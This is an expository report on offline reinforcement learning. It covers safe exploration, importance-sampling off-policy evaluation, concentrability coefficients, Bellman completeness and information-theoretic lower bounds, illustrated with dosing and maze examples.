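# Data coverage and hardness results in offline reinforcement learning

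## Learning from a fixed dataset and the risk it is meant to avoid

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making program from a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. In the offline version, the program learns only from the records. For example, it can learn a rule for choosing doses from treatment records, or a rule for steering from driving logs, and it doesn't affect patients or traffic until someone uses the finished rule.

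Older papers call offline reinforcement learning "batch reinforcement learning". Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that name because "batch" also describes methods that repeatedly collect new data in instalments. They also distinguish offline learning from the wider family of off-policy methods. Off-policy methods learn from actions chosen by a different policy and often collect more data as they learn, whereas offline methods use only a fixed dataset.

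Much of the appeal of learning from a fixed dataset is safety, because the program does not experiment while it learns. How much danger this removes, and where the remaining danger arises, depends largely on *coverage*, the degree to which the records contain the situations a new rule would encounter and the actions it would take.

### Why trial and error can do harm

A learner that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never find a better one. It has to take some actions that look poor on present evidence, just to see what they do. This is exploration, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made its dangers one of their five research problems about accidents, under the heading "safe exploration". In an Atari game, they point out, a bad experiment costs some points. A robot helicopter can fly into the ground, and a program running a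 power grid has more ways to fail than its designers can list. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. (These are illustrations; the paper reports no such incident.)

The term "safe exploration" is older than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), the paper people often trace it to. That paper already refers to a "sizable literature" on the subject, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits the problem to a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda.

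Standard exploration rules don't account for danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some small fraction of the time. R-max treats every untried action as excellent until the evidence shows otherwise, so it would lead an agent to try dangerous actions, such as touching an electrical outlet. More sophisticated methods follow one exploratory plan over many steps, which could do more damage than isolated random actions. Engineers can hard-code a safeguard, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it is close to the ground, but this works only when the possible failures are few and all of them have been anticipated.

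Two of the remedies in the 2016 paper, expert demonstrations and practice in a simulator, keep the learner away from the real world for a while. Simulators work for helicopters but are much less useful when the environment contains people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) notes that accurate simulators of a patient's biology or a student's psychology are hard to come by. Real-world experiments are often "unsafe, illegal, or costly" (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*). That leaves logs of ordinary operations, such as doctors' records of past treatments, which already contain states, choices and outcomes.

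### Where the costs can fall

A program that never explores can still cause harm at other stages, and caution has its own drawbacks.

Someone took every action in the dataset, and any damage those actions did can be called *collection harm*. If doctors treated their patients exactly as they would have anyway, recording the treatments added no harm, and this case makes offline learning look very attractive. But such a log may contain little variety in its actions. Jiang and Xie mention that operators of one-step decision systems often add a small amount of uniformly random choice so that the log will be useful later. This is still exploration, but responsibility for it has moved from the learning algorithm to the operators.

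*Deployment harm is* the damage the learned rule does when it first goes into use. The new rule is meant to act differently from the old one, so it will reach situations that the old one rarely reached. Levine and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every situation in the data but still errs with probability ε on situations of that kind. Over H decisions, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If the learner can instead run its own rule and ask for the correct action wherever it ends up, the bound grows only as Hε, but this requires acting during learning, which offline learning is meant to avoid. With 20 decisions and a 1% error rate, the two terms are 4 mistakes and 0.2.

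The remaining drawback, *forgone benefit*, is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in incident reports. If a better treatment exists but no doctor in the records tried it, the algorithm may be unable to find it. Levine and colleagues put exploration "outside the scope of the algorithm" and assume that the data contain enough good outcomes to learn from. In a footnote, they add that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal result. That seems too pessimistic even for 2020. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists a positive result by Antos and colleagues from 2008, though it needs strong assumptions.

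### The vocabulary of the theory

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the *state* contains everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next. For a patient in intensive care, it might be the blood pressure, some laboratory values and the drugs already running. The decision-maker chooses an *action*, such as raising a dose. A reward follows, and then a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the new state depends only on the current state and action.

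A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Examples are the rule "raise the dose if the pressure is below 65" and the habit of a driver who brakes at nine out of ten amber lights. The *behaviour policy*, π_b, is the policy that generated the actions in the dataset. In hospital records, it is the mixed habits of the doctors on shift, which quite possibly nobody has written down.

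The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in one episode. For example, six dosing decisions a day over a five-day stay give H = 30. Some papers instead let the process run forever and use a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and the problem behaves roughly as if its horizon were 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

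The *value function* of a policy is the total reward to expect from a given start:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\textstyle\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

For a patient with low pressure, Q^π(low pressure, give fluids) is the expected outcome of giving fluids now and following policy π from then on. The value of the whole policy, J(π), is the expected outcome of following π from the start, averaged over arriving patients.

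The *occupancy* of a policy is how often it visits each pair of state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\textstyle\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi[s_t=s,\ a_t=a].$$

If 3% of a driving policy's decisions are to brake on a wet road, the occupancy of that state-action pair is 0.03, ignoring discounting. If the pair makes up 0.1% of the driving log, it occurs thirty times as often under the policy as in the log. The rest of this report uses ratios of this kind.

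Real problems have too many states to list, so algorithms search a set of candidate value functions, such as all linear formulas in certain measurements or all settings of a neural network. *Realizability* means that the set contains the true value function. If a patient does worst when blood pressure is very low or very high, no straight line in blood pressure can be the true value function, so a set of straight lines is not realizable.

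*Bellman completeness* asks for more. Take any candidate f and look one step ahead with it, adding the immediate reward to f's discounted prediction for the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. Completeness holds if the result always lies in the set too. Many offline algorithms fit a value function by repeating this step, so a look-ahead that falls outside the set can bring in a new error at every round.

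A braking car shows that a set of candidate value functions can contain the true one without being complete. Let the state be the speed v and the brake temperature T. The only action is to brake, which halves the speed and heats the brakes in proportion to v², and the reward at each step is −v. The true value function is −v/(1 − γ/2), a straight line in v. The set of all functions a + bv contains it and is also complete, because looking one step ahead from any function of this form gives another. If the candidates are instead a + bv + cT, the set still contains the true value function but is no longer complete, because the next step's temperature depends on v² and no candidate has a v² term. Adding that term as well would restore completeness. Jiang and Xie stress this awkward property, as does Che, that a richer set can break the condition that made the method work. In ordinary statistics,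 making a model richer at least does not lose the truth.

*Sample complexity* is the number of data points an algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For example, a standard inequality shows that data from 738 patients who received one fixed treatment are enough to estimate its recovery rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number is an upper bound on the sample complexity. An information-theoretic *lower bound* is a proof that no algorithm can reach the stated accuracy and probability with fewer than some number of data points, however much computing power it has.

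Suppose one patient in 1,000 carries a gene that determines how a drug acts. In one possible world the drug cures carriers, and in another, otherwise identical, it kills them. A dataset of 100 patients contains no carriers about 90% of the time, and in that case its distribution is the same in both worlds. Any method then gives carriers the same advice in both worlds, so it does badly in one of them. The hardness results in later sections are mostly elaborations of this argument. They are worst-case results, which show that a hard pair of worlds exists, not that any particular hospital's data is hard to learn from. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if its sample complexity grows polynomially in quantities such as the horizon, and intractable if it grows exponentially.

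### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a given policy π would have done, using only data from π_b. This is a more modest goal than finding the best policy. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, approached it with importance sampling, a classical statistical technique that uses samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another.

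The derivation takes a few lines. Write τ for a trajectory, the full record of one episode, and G(τ) for its total discounted reward. The value of π is the average of G over the trajectories that π would produce, and multiplying and dividing by the probability under π_b changes nothing:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau).$$

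The right-hand side is an average over the trajectories that π_b produces, and those are the ones in the log. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, times the probability of each action given the state, times the probability of each next state given both. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Everything else cancels, and the weight on a trajectory is

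$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

We therefore multiply each recorded episode's total reward by its weight and take the mean. If doctors gave a drug in a quarter of such cases and the new policy would give it in half of them, each recorded use counts double. This estimate requires no model of the patient, and it is right on average if we know the behaviour policy's probabilities and π_b gave some chance to every action that π might take.

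"On average" is the catch. Suppose the ratio at a single step is never more than C. A product of H such ratios can then be as large as Cᴴ. The weights average exactly 1 under the behaviour policy, so the mean of w² is at most the largest weight times the mean weight, which is Cᴴ. If no episode earns more than V, the typical error from n episodes is at most about

$$V\sqrt{C^H/n},$$

and reaching accuracy ε with this guarantee takes on the order of CᴴV²/ε² episodes. Jiang and Xie note the one comfortable case, in which C exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H. With 20 steps and a ratio of 1.05, the largest weight is 2.7. A ratio of 1.5 brings it to about 3,300. In other words the method is good at judging policies that barely differ from current practice.

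Statisticians have refined the estimate in several ways. One is to drop the ratios that come after a given reward, since later decisions cannot affect it. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias but usually steadies the result. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a predicted value function and reweight only its errors, so when the prediction is good, the unstable weights multiply only small errors. All of these help in practice, but Jiang and Xie judge that the broad dependence on the horizon remains. Jiang and Li also give a reason to expect that such refinements cannot remove it in general. For problems in which the state is the entire history, so that two courses of treatment never lead to the same state once they differ, they proved a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased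 estimator, and their own estimator attains it in some cases.

### One state, two actions, twenty steps

Most problems are not like that, and an example from Jiang and Xie shows how wasteful the method is when states recur. The example has one state and two actions, A and B. It could describe a stable patient who takes one of two drugs each day, where yesterday's drug has no effect on today. A coin flip chooses the drug each day for 20 days. The policy to evaluate is "always A".

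On each day the new policy picks A with probability 1 and the coin picked it with probability ½, so the ratio is 2 if the patient took A and 0 if the patient took B. A record's weight is the product of its 20 daily ratios, so it is 0 if the patient ever took B and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 if the patient took A every day. About one patient in a million takes A every day.

Suppose the log holds 10,000 patients. The chance that at least one of them took A every day is just under 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate is exactly zero, whatever the drug does. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't help, since that sum is also zero. If one patient did take A every day, the estimate is about 105 times that patient's total reward. The estimates average out to the true value over many datasets, but that doesn't help someone who has only one.

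Yet the same log contains about 100,000 patient-days on drug A. If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, averaging the rewards from those days estimates the drug's daily effect with a standard error below 0.002, and the 20-day total to within roughly 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 20. The problem is easy because all those patients passed through the same state, so a day on A is informative whatever the patient took on the other days.

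In terms of occupancy, "always A" puts probability 1 on the pair (state, A) and the log puts ½ on it. The ratio is 2, and it stays 2 even if the course lasts a thousand days. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, show that the ratio for a state and action at a given time is the average trajectory weight over all recorded histories that reach them at that time. In this example, a fraction 1/2¹⁹ of the patients who took A on day 20 had also taken it on every earlier day. Each of these patients has weight 2²⁰ and the rest have weight zero, so the average is 2. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of plain importance sampling always grows exponentially with the horizon, while in some cases weighting by state and action reduces this to growth with the square of the horizon.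 The advantage can disappear over short horizons. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the plain estimate has variance 0.23 and the state-and-action estimate has variance 0.32.

The same thing can happen with more than one state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which gave the problem its name, arranges the states in a circle. The behaviour policy usually steps clockwise, and the target policy steps anticlockwise with the same probability. Their trajectories are very different, so the trajectory weights explode. But by symmetry each policy spends equal time in every state, so the correct weight is just the ratio of their action probabilities for one step.

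Weighting states instead of trajectories requires knowing how often the new policy visits each state. In the circle, symmetry supplies these frequencies. In a hospital nobody knows them, so an algorithm has to estimate them, or a value function, from the data, which requires assumptions such as realizability and completeness. The recorded state also has to match the real one. If doctors reacted to a patient's pallor and the records leave it out, two patients who look the same in the data may be in different states and should not be merged. Trajectory weights avoid this problem because they don't merge states, but they can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon.

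Even so, the difference between a million and 2 is why the theory measures coverage by states and actions. Its basic quantity is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution. The next section covers its history. In the example, the ratio is 2 because doctors chose between the drugs by flipping a coin. If they had chosen drug A on one day in a hundred, the ratio would be 100. If they had never chosen it, the ratio would be infinite and no estimator could recover the drug's effect from the log. But flipping a coin between two drugs for 20 days is an experiment on patients, and if drug B is harmful, half the patient-days in that very informative dataset were spent on a harmful drug.

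## 1996 to 2019: concentrability coefficients and the conjecture about what is necessary

The two-drug example had only one state, so averaging the recorded rewards was enough. In larger problems, an algorithm has to fit a value function to the data by regression. An early example with two states showed that this can go wrong.

### Two states and unlimited data

Value iteration is the classical way to compute a value function. It starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces it with the result of looking one step ahead from every state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the true value function. *Fitted* value iteration adapts this to large problems by replacing the result of each look-ahead with the candidate function closest to it in the least-squares sense.

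*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) showed that the fitted version can diverge even with a realizable set of candidate functions and no sampling error. In its example, state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to itself. There are no decisions to make and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The candidate functions assign the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2, for any number w. Setting w = 0 gives the true values, so the set is realizable. The algorithm also knows the transitions exactly, which is as good as having infinite data.

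Let the current guess be w_t. Whichever state we look ahead from, the next state is state 2, so the look-ahead value is 2γw_t in both. The next guess is the w that minimizes

$$(w-2\gamma w_t)^2+(2w-2\gamma w_t)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γw_t, so

$$w_{t+1}=\tfrac{6}{5}\,\gamma\,w_t.$$

If γ is greater than 5/6, w grows without limit from any nonzero starting guess. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies w by 1.188, so a starting guess of 1 grows to about 5,500 after 50 rounds.

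The look-ahead gives both states the same value, while every candidate except zero gives state 2 twice the value of state 1. The candidate closest to the look-ahead is therefore too low in state 1 and too high in state 2, and the next look-ahead uses only the value of state 2. The set is realizable but not Bellman complete. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) measures this defect by the "inherent Bellman error", the largest distance between the look-ahead of any candidate and the nearest function in the set. In this example the error is infinite, because the distance grows in proportion to w.

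This happens despite good coverage. Each state has half the weight in the regression, so no policy could visit either one more than twice as often as the data do. The outcome does depend on the proportions, however. If state 1 has weight p, the same calculation gives a multiplier of γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p), which is 1.2γ at p = ½ and falls to γ at p = 0. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved a general result of this kind for temporal-difference learning, a related method that adjusts the value function a little after each transition. With linear functions, it converges if the states appear in the data as often as the process itself visits them in the long run, and it can diverge otherwise. In this example, the process ends up in state 2 and stays there, which corresponds to p = 0. An offline learner usually lacks this guarantee because a different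 policy generated its data.

### From worst errors to average errors

Guarantees for fitted value iteration that predate this line of work assumed that in every round the fitted function is within ε of the exact look-ahead *at every state*. Under that assumption, the resulting policy eventually loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best one. But least-squares regression only makes the error small on average over the data, and it can leave a large error in a state that the data rarely contain. With N equally weighted states, an average absolute error of ε is compatible with an error of Nε in one of them, so a guarantee that allows for this is useless for a problem with a billion states.

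Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, replaced the factor N with a measure of how strongly a policy can concentrate on states that are rare in the data. The idea goes back to a 2003 paper by Munos on a related algorithm, policy iteration. Its original coefficient compares single transitions with the distribution μ of states in the data:

$$C(\mu)=\max_{x,a,y}\frac{P(y\mid x,a)}{\mu(y)}.$$

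If ε is now the root-mean-square error of each fit under μ, the loss is at most √C(μ) · 2γε/(1 − γ)². The old bound has the same form, with 1 in place of √C(μ), but its ε is much harder to make small.

This first coefficient is small when the dynamics are noisy. If every action sends the patient to a uniformly random state, and the data are uniform too, it equals 1. But a single deterministic transition raises it to N under uniform data, even if the transition does no harm. Munos therefore defined a second version that looks at where policies end up. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the distribution of states after m steps, under any sequence of policies, and the data distribution. The coefficient is a weighted average over future times:

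$$C_2=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1}m\,\gamma^{m-1}c(m).$$

Suppose every policy permutes the states, so that each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. A uniform starting distribution then stays uniform, so C₂ = 1, although C(μ) = N. If some policy instead sends every state to the same state, C₂ is also N. Munos also works through a chain of N states in which each step to the left or right succeeds with probability 0.9. A policy that always goes left accumulates probability at the left end slowly enough that c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. For γ = 0.99, this makes C₂ at most about 180, however many states the chain has.

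These results took the size of the fitting error as given. Munos and Szepesvári worked out how many samples keep it small, and bounded the final loss in terms of the sample size, the concentrability coefficient and the inherent Bellman error. Their algorithm did not learn from a log, since it could request samples from any state in a simulator. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, instead used one recorded trajectory of a behaviour policy. Their earlier paper, *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (2007), covered continuous actions, given a trajectory that was "sufficiently rich". The result relies heavily on this condition, and whether it holds depends on the behaviour policy.

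The *Bellman error* of a candidate value function f is f − 𝒯^π f, the difference between its prediction and its one-step look-ahead. Only the true value function has zero error everywhere, so a natural method is to choose the candidate with the smallest average squared error. With a log, unlike with a simulator, this average is hard to estimate because the look-ahead is an average over possible next states and each record contains only one.

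Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 100, with no immediate reward and negligible discounting. The correct prediction is 50, but it differs from every recorded outcome by 50, giving a squared error of 2,500. A candidate that wrongly values both next states at 50 has no error on these records. The naive method therefore favours functions that understate the difference between good and bad outcomes. With a simulator, one can remove this bias by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action. Antos and colleagues instead fit a second function to the same outcomes, use its remaining error to estimate the noise, and subtract that estimate. As Jiang and Xie explain, this works if the set of functions contains the exact look-ahead of every candidate, which is the same Bellman completeness condition used for iterative algorithms, although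 this algorithm doesn't iterate.

### How the coefficient enters the error bound

The modern argument for off-policy evaluation takes four steps. Let μ now be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and define the coefficient of one policy as

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Write b = f − 𝒯^π f for the Bellman error and J_f(π) for the policy's value as predicted by f, averaged over starting states. The first step is an exact identity:

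$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\,b(s,a)\,].$$

It holds because the discounted Bellman errors telescope when summed along the path π follows. At time t, the error is, on average, f(s_t, a_t) minus the reward and minus γf(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}). After discounting, the last term cancels the first term of the next step's error. This leaves the initial prediction f(s₀, a₀) minus the discounted rewards, which on average is the error in the predicted value. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the occupancy is scaled to sum to 1.

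We can check the formula on the two-state example. Starting in state 1, the occupancy is 1 − γ on state 1 and γ on state 2. The Bellman error is w − 2γw in state 1 and 2w − 2γw in state 2. Their weighted average is (1 − γ)w, so the formula gives an error of w. This is correct because f predicts w in state 1 and the true value is zero.

The second step replaces the average of b with its root mean square, which is never smaller in size:

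$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b^2]}.$$

The third step changes the distribution. We need the error where π goes, but regression controls it where the data are. Since d^π is at most C_π times μ at every pair,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b^2]=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,b(s,a)^2\le C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[b^2].$$

The fourth step is ordinary statistics. With n independent records, a complete set of |ℱ| candidates and total rewards of at most V, the method of Antos and colleagues finds a function whose mean squared Bellman error on the data distribution is at most about V² log(|ℱ|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting the steps together, and leaving out a constant factor,

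$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a fixed accuracy, the required n is therefore proportional to C_π. If doctors prescribed drug A on one day in a hundred instead of one day in two, the bound for "always A" would require fifty times as much data. In this example, the data requirement grows exponentially with the length of treatment under trajectory weighting but not under this bound, which relies on completeness.

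### Why a greedy learner needs data on every policy

Evaluating one given policy requires coverage of that policy. To *find* a good policy, the standard method is *fitted Q-iteration*, which Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2005. For every record of a state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, it computes the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a'),$$

using the current function f. It then fits a new function to these targets by regression and repeats. At the end it outputs the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted value in each state. Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games, follow the same basic scheme with a neural network.

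Let π_f be the greedy policy for f, π\* the best policy, and 𝒯 the look-ahead that uses the best next action. Applying the identity from the first step to both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_f)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal Tf-f]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal Tf]\Big).$$

The first term is large if f underrates the best policy, and keeping it small requires data on what the best policy does, which seems unavoidable. The second term is large if f overrates the policy that the algorithm has just chosen, and keeping it small requires data on that chosen policy. Nobody knows in advance which policy this will be, because it depends on random errors in the data. The usual solution is to assume that the data cover every greedy policy the candidate set could produce. This is all-policy coverage, and its coefficient is the largest C_π over those policies.

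A small example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose 999 patients took drug A, which cures 80%, and one patient took drug B, which cures 50%. If the one patient on B recovers, which happens half the time, B's estimated cure rate is 100% and the greedy rule gives B to everyone. The best policy, "always A", has a coefficient of almost exactly 1, so the data cover it very well, but the coefficient of "always B" is 1,000. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a similar two-option problem to argue that the standard assumption is unreasonable. The error bounds in the theorems depend on the worst-covered policy, even when a good policy is well covered. Later methods avoid this dependence by choosing cautiously instead of greedily, as the section on pessimism explains.

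All-policy coverage also requires the data to include dangerous actions. If the coefficient is at most C, every state-action pair must appear in the data at least 1/C times as often as under the policy that visits it most. For example, if C is 100 and some greedy policy would give an overdose in 30% of its decisions, at least 0.3% of the recorded decisions must be overdoses. The guarantee protects patients at deployment because the data already contain enough overdoses to learn that they are dangerous.

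Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gave a streamlined analysis of fitted Q-iteration under all-policy coverage and completeness. To come within εV of the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of records on the order of

$$n\approx\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Their coefficient C is slightly stricter than C_π above. It compares the data with the distribution that any policy, including one that changes over time, produces at each individual step, whereas C_π uses the discounted average over steps. The formula is useful for seeing how the data requirement scales, but not for planning a study. With C = 2, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, it gives about 200 billion records, before multiplying by the constant that the notation omits.

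### Trees, mazes and the best possible dataset

Collecting data uniformly over all states and actions guarantees that C is finite, but C may be as large as the number of state-action pairs. Che gives the example of Go, where players can reach almost every position under some policy, so a uniform dataset would need to be enormous. This leaves open whether a better choice of data would reduce C.

In some environments, no data distribution can keep the concentrability coefficient small. One example is a tree of depth H in which each of |𝒜| actions leads to a new branch. A course of treatment has this form if the recorded state is the patient's entire history. The tree has |𝒜|^H endpoints, and for each one, some policy reaches it with certainty. The probabilities that the data assign to the endpoints sum to at most 1, so at least one endpoint has probability 1/|𝒜|^H or less. For the policy that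 reaches that endpoint, the ratio of its probability to the data's probability there is at least |𝒜|^H. With two drugs and 20 days, that is 1,048,576, the same as the largest trajectory weight in the two-drug example.

Chen and Jiang showed that the large coefficient for the tree reflects the difficulty of the problem, not just a weakness of the proof. In their construction, every endpoint gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is ½ at every endpoint except one, where it is ½ + ε. The algorithm is given the whole tree and sets of functions that satisfy realizability and completeness, but not which endpoint is special. The logarithm of the number of candidate functions is only H log|𝒜|, about 14 for two drugs and 20 days, so the size of the set cannot explain the difficulty.

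Finding the special endpoint is now the same as finding the best of |𝒜|^H slot machines, which takes on the order of |𝒜|^H/ε² trials. For two drugs, 20 days and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100 million. This holds even for an algorithm that explores freely. Since the transitions are known and deterministic, such an algorithm could visit the endpoints in any proportions and then run any offline method on the results. So no offline method can do better, even with the most favourable data distribution. All-policy coverage is therefore partly an assumption about the environment, and in a tree no way of collecting data can make it true.

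Other environments are much kinder. Picture a robot in a maze of 100 cells that sees only camera images. There may be billions of possible images, but each one comes from some cell, and the probability of an image depends only on the cell. The distribution of images under any policy is then a mixture of 100 fixed distributions, one per cell. More generally, an environment is *low-rank* with dimension d if its transition probabilities factor as

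$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\psi_i(s').$$

In such environments there is always a data distribution with C at most |𝒜|d. For a robot with four actions in this maze, the bound is 400, regardless of the number of images.

Chen and Jiang's proof for the maze is short. Treat the state distribution that a policy produces at a given step as a vector. All these vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Choose d of them that span the largest possible volume. Any other distribution ν is a combination of the chosen ones, ν = α₁ν₁ + … + α_dν_d, and no coefficient can exceed 1 in size, because exchanging ν for the corresponding ν_j would then give a larger volume. Let the data be an equal mixture of the chosen distributions. Since probabilities are never negative,

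$$\nu(s)\le\sum_{j}|\alpha_j|\,\nu_j(s)\le\sum_{j}\nu_j(s)=d\,\mu(s).$$

Choosing the recorded actions uniformly at random adds a factor of at most |𝒜|.

This proves that a good dataset *exists*. To collect it, someone would have to know which d policies to run, run them all, and act at random in the states they reach. This is harmless in a maze, but on a hospital ward it would be a programme of deliberate exploration. There is no particular reason to expect the ward's ordinary records to resemble the data such a programme would produce.

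### Coverage as the value functions see it

The coefficient C_π compares raw probabilities, so it is infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that is missing from the data. Regression can often do better than this, since it predicts the effect of an unrecorded dose from nearby ones. The third step of the derivation only needs to control Bellman errors of candidate functions, and not arbitrary functions of the state and action. Jiang and Xie therefore replace C_π with

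$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}.$$

Suppose the candidates are linear in a vector φ(s,a) of d features. Under completeness the look-ahead is linear too, and so is the Bellman error. The coefficient is then at most

$$\max_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u},$$

where Σ_π and Σ_μ are the averages of φφᵀ under the policy and in the data. The data need to contain every *direction* in feature space that the policy uses, even if they never contain the same states and actions.

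The second step of the derivation is wasteful as well. It replaced the average Bellman error with its root mean square, so positive and negative errors could no longer cancel. Skipping that step gives a smaller coefficient, with the square outside the average:

$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal T^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

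The inequality is for the linear case, where the data have to cover only one direction, the policy's mean feature vector.

The three coefficients take different values in a one-step dosing problem. Let x be the deviation from the standard dose, and suppose the expected outcome is linear in x, so the features are (1, x). In the records, 98% of patients received the standard dose, 1% received one unit more and 1% received one unit less. A new policy would give half the patients half a unit more and the other half half a unit less. Nobody in the records received either dose, so C_π is infinite. The coefficient for feature directions is 12.5, because the average of x² is 0.25 under the policy and 0.02 in the data. The last coefficient is 1, because the policy's mean feature vector is (1, 0), the same as for the standard dose. An error in the estimated slope changes the predicted outcomes of the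 two doses by equal and opposite amounts, so it cancels in the policy's average outcome.

They don't cancel for the individual patient. A small C^avg guarantees an accurate estimate of the policy's overall value, but to know which of the two doses is better, we need the slope, for which the relevant coefficient is 12.5. All of this also assumes that the line is straight. If the benefit falls off sharply half a unit above the standard dose, no record will show it. The refined coefficients require less of the data because they rely more on the choice of functions.

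A stronger condition, *feature coverage*, requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_μ to be above some positive number σ, so that the data contain every feature direction to some degree. If feature vectors have length at most 1, feature coverage keeps C^sq below 1/σ for all policies. But this bound uses completeness to make the Bellman errors linear, and the lower bounds in the next section show how badly offline learning can fail without completeness.

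### Which of the assumptions are necessary?

By 2019, the positive results rested on two assumptions that are hard to check and often hard to believe. Chen and Jiang asked whether anyone could prove similar guarantees without these assumptions, and whether the assumptions hold in interesting problems. They used the tree to answer the first question for concentrability and the maze to answer the second.

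Whether completeness is necessary was harder to settle. The 1996 example shows only that one algorithm fails. Because the example has just two states, another algorithm can count transitions, build a table and read off the correct values. Showing that completeness (or something else beyond realizability) is necessary requires an information-theoretic lower bound for some family of problems with good coverage and a realizable set of functions. Chen and Jiang looked for such a family and could not find one, but they did find out why two natural strategies for constructing it fail.

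A standard way to prove a lower bound in statistics is to construct exponentially many possible environments and show that telling them apart takes too much data. But if the algorithm receives the list ℳ of possible environments, it can compute the optimal value function of each one, and the look-ahead of each of those functions in each environment. These look-aheads include every one that the method of Antos and colleagues needs, so completeness holds without a further assumption. The sample size then grows with C log|ℳ|, which is manageable even when ℳ is exponentially large. Any lower-bound proof therefore has to prevent the algorithm from exploiting such a list.

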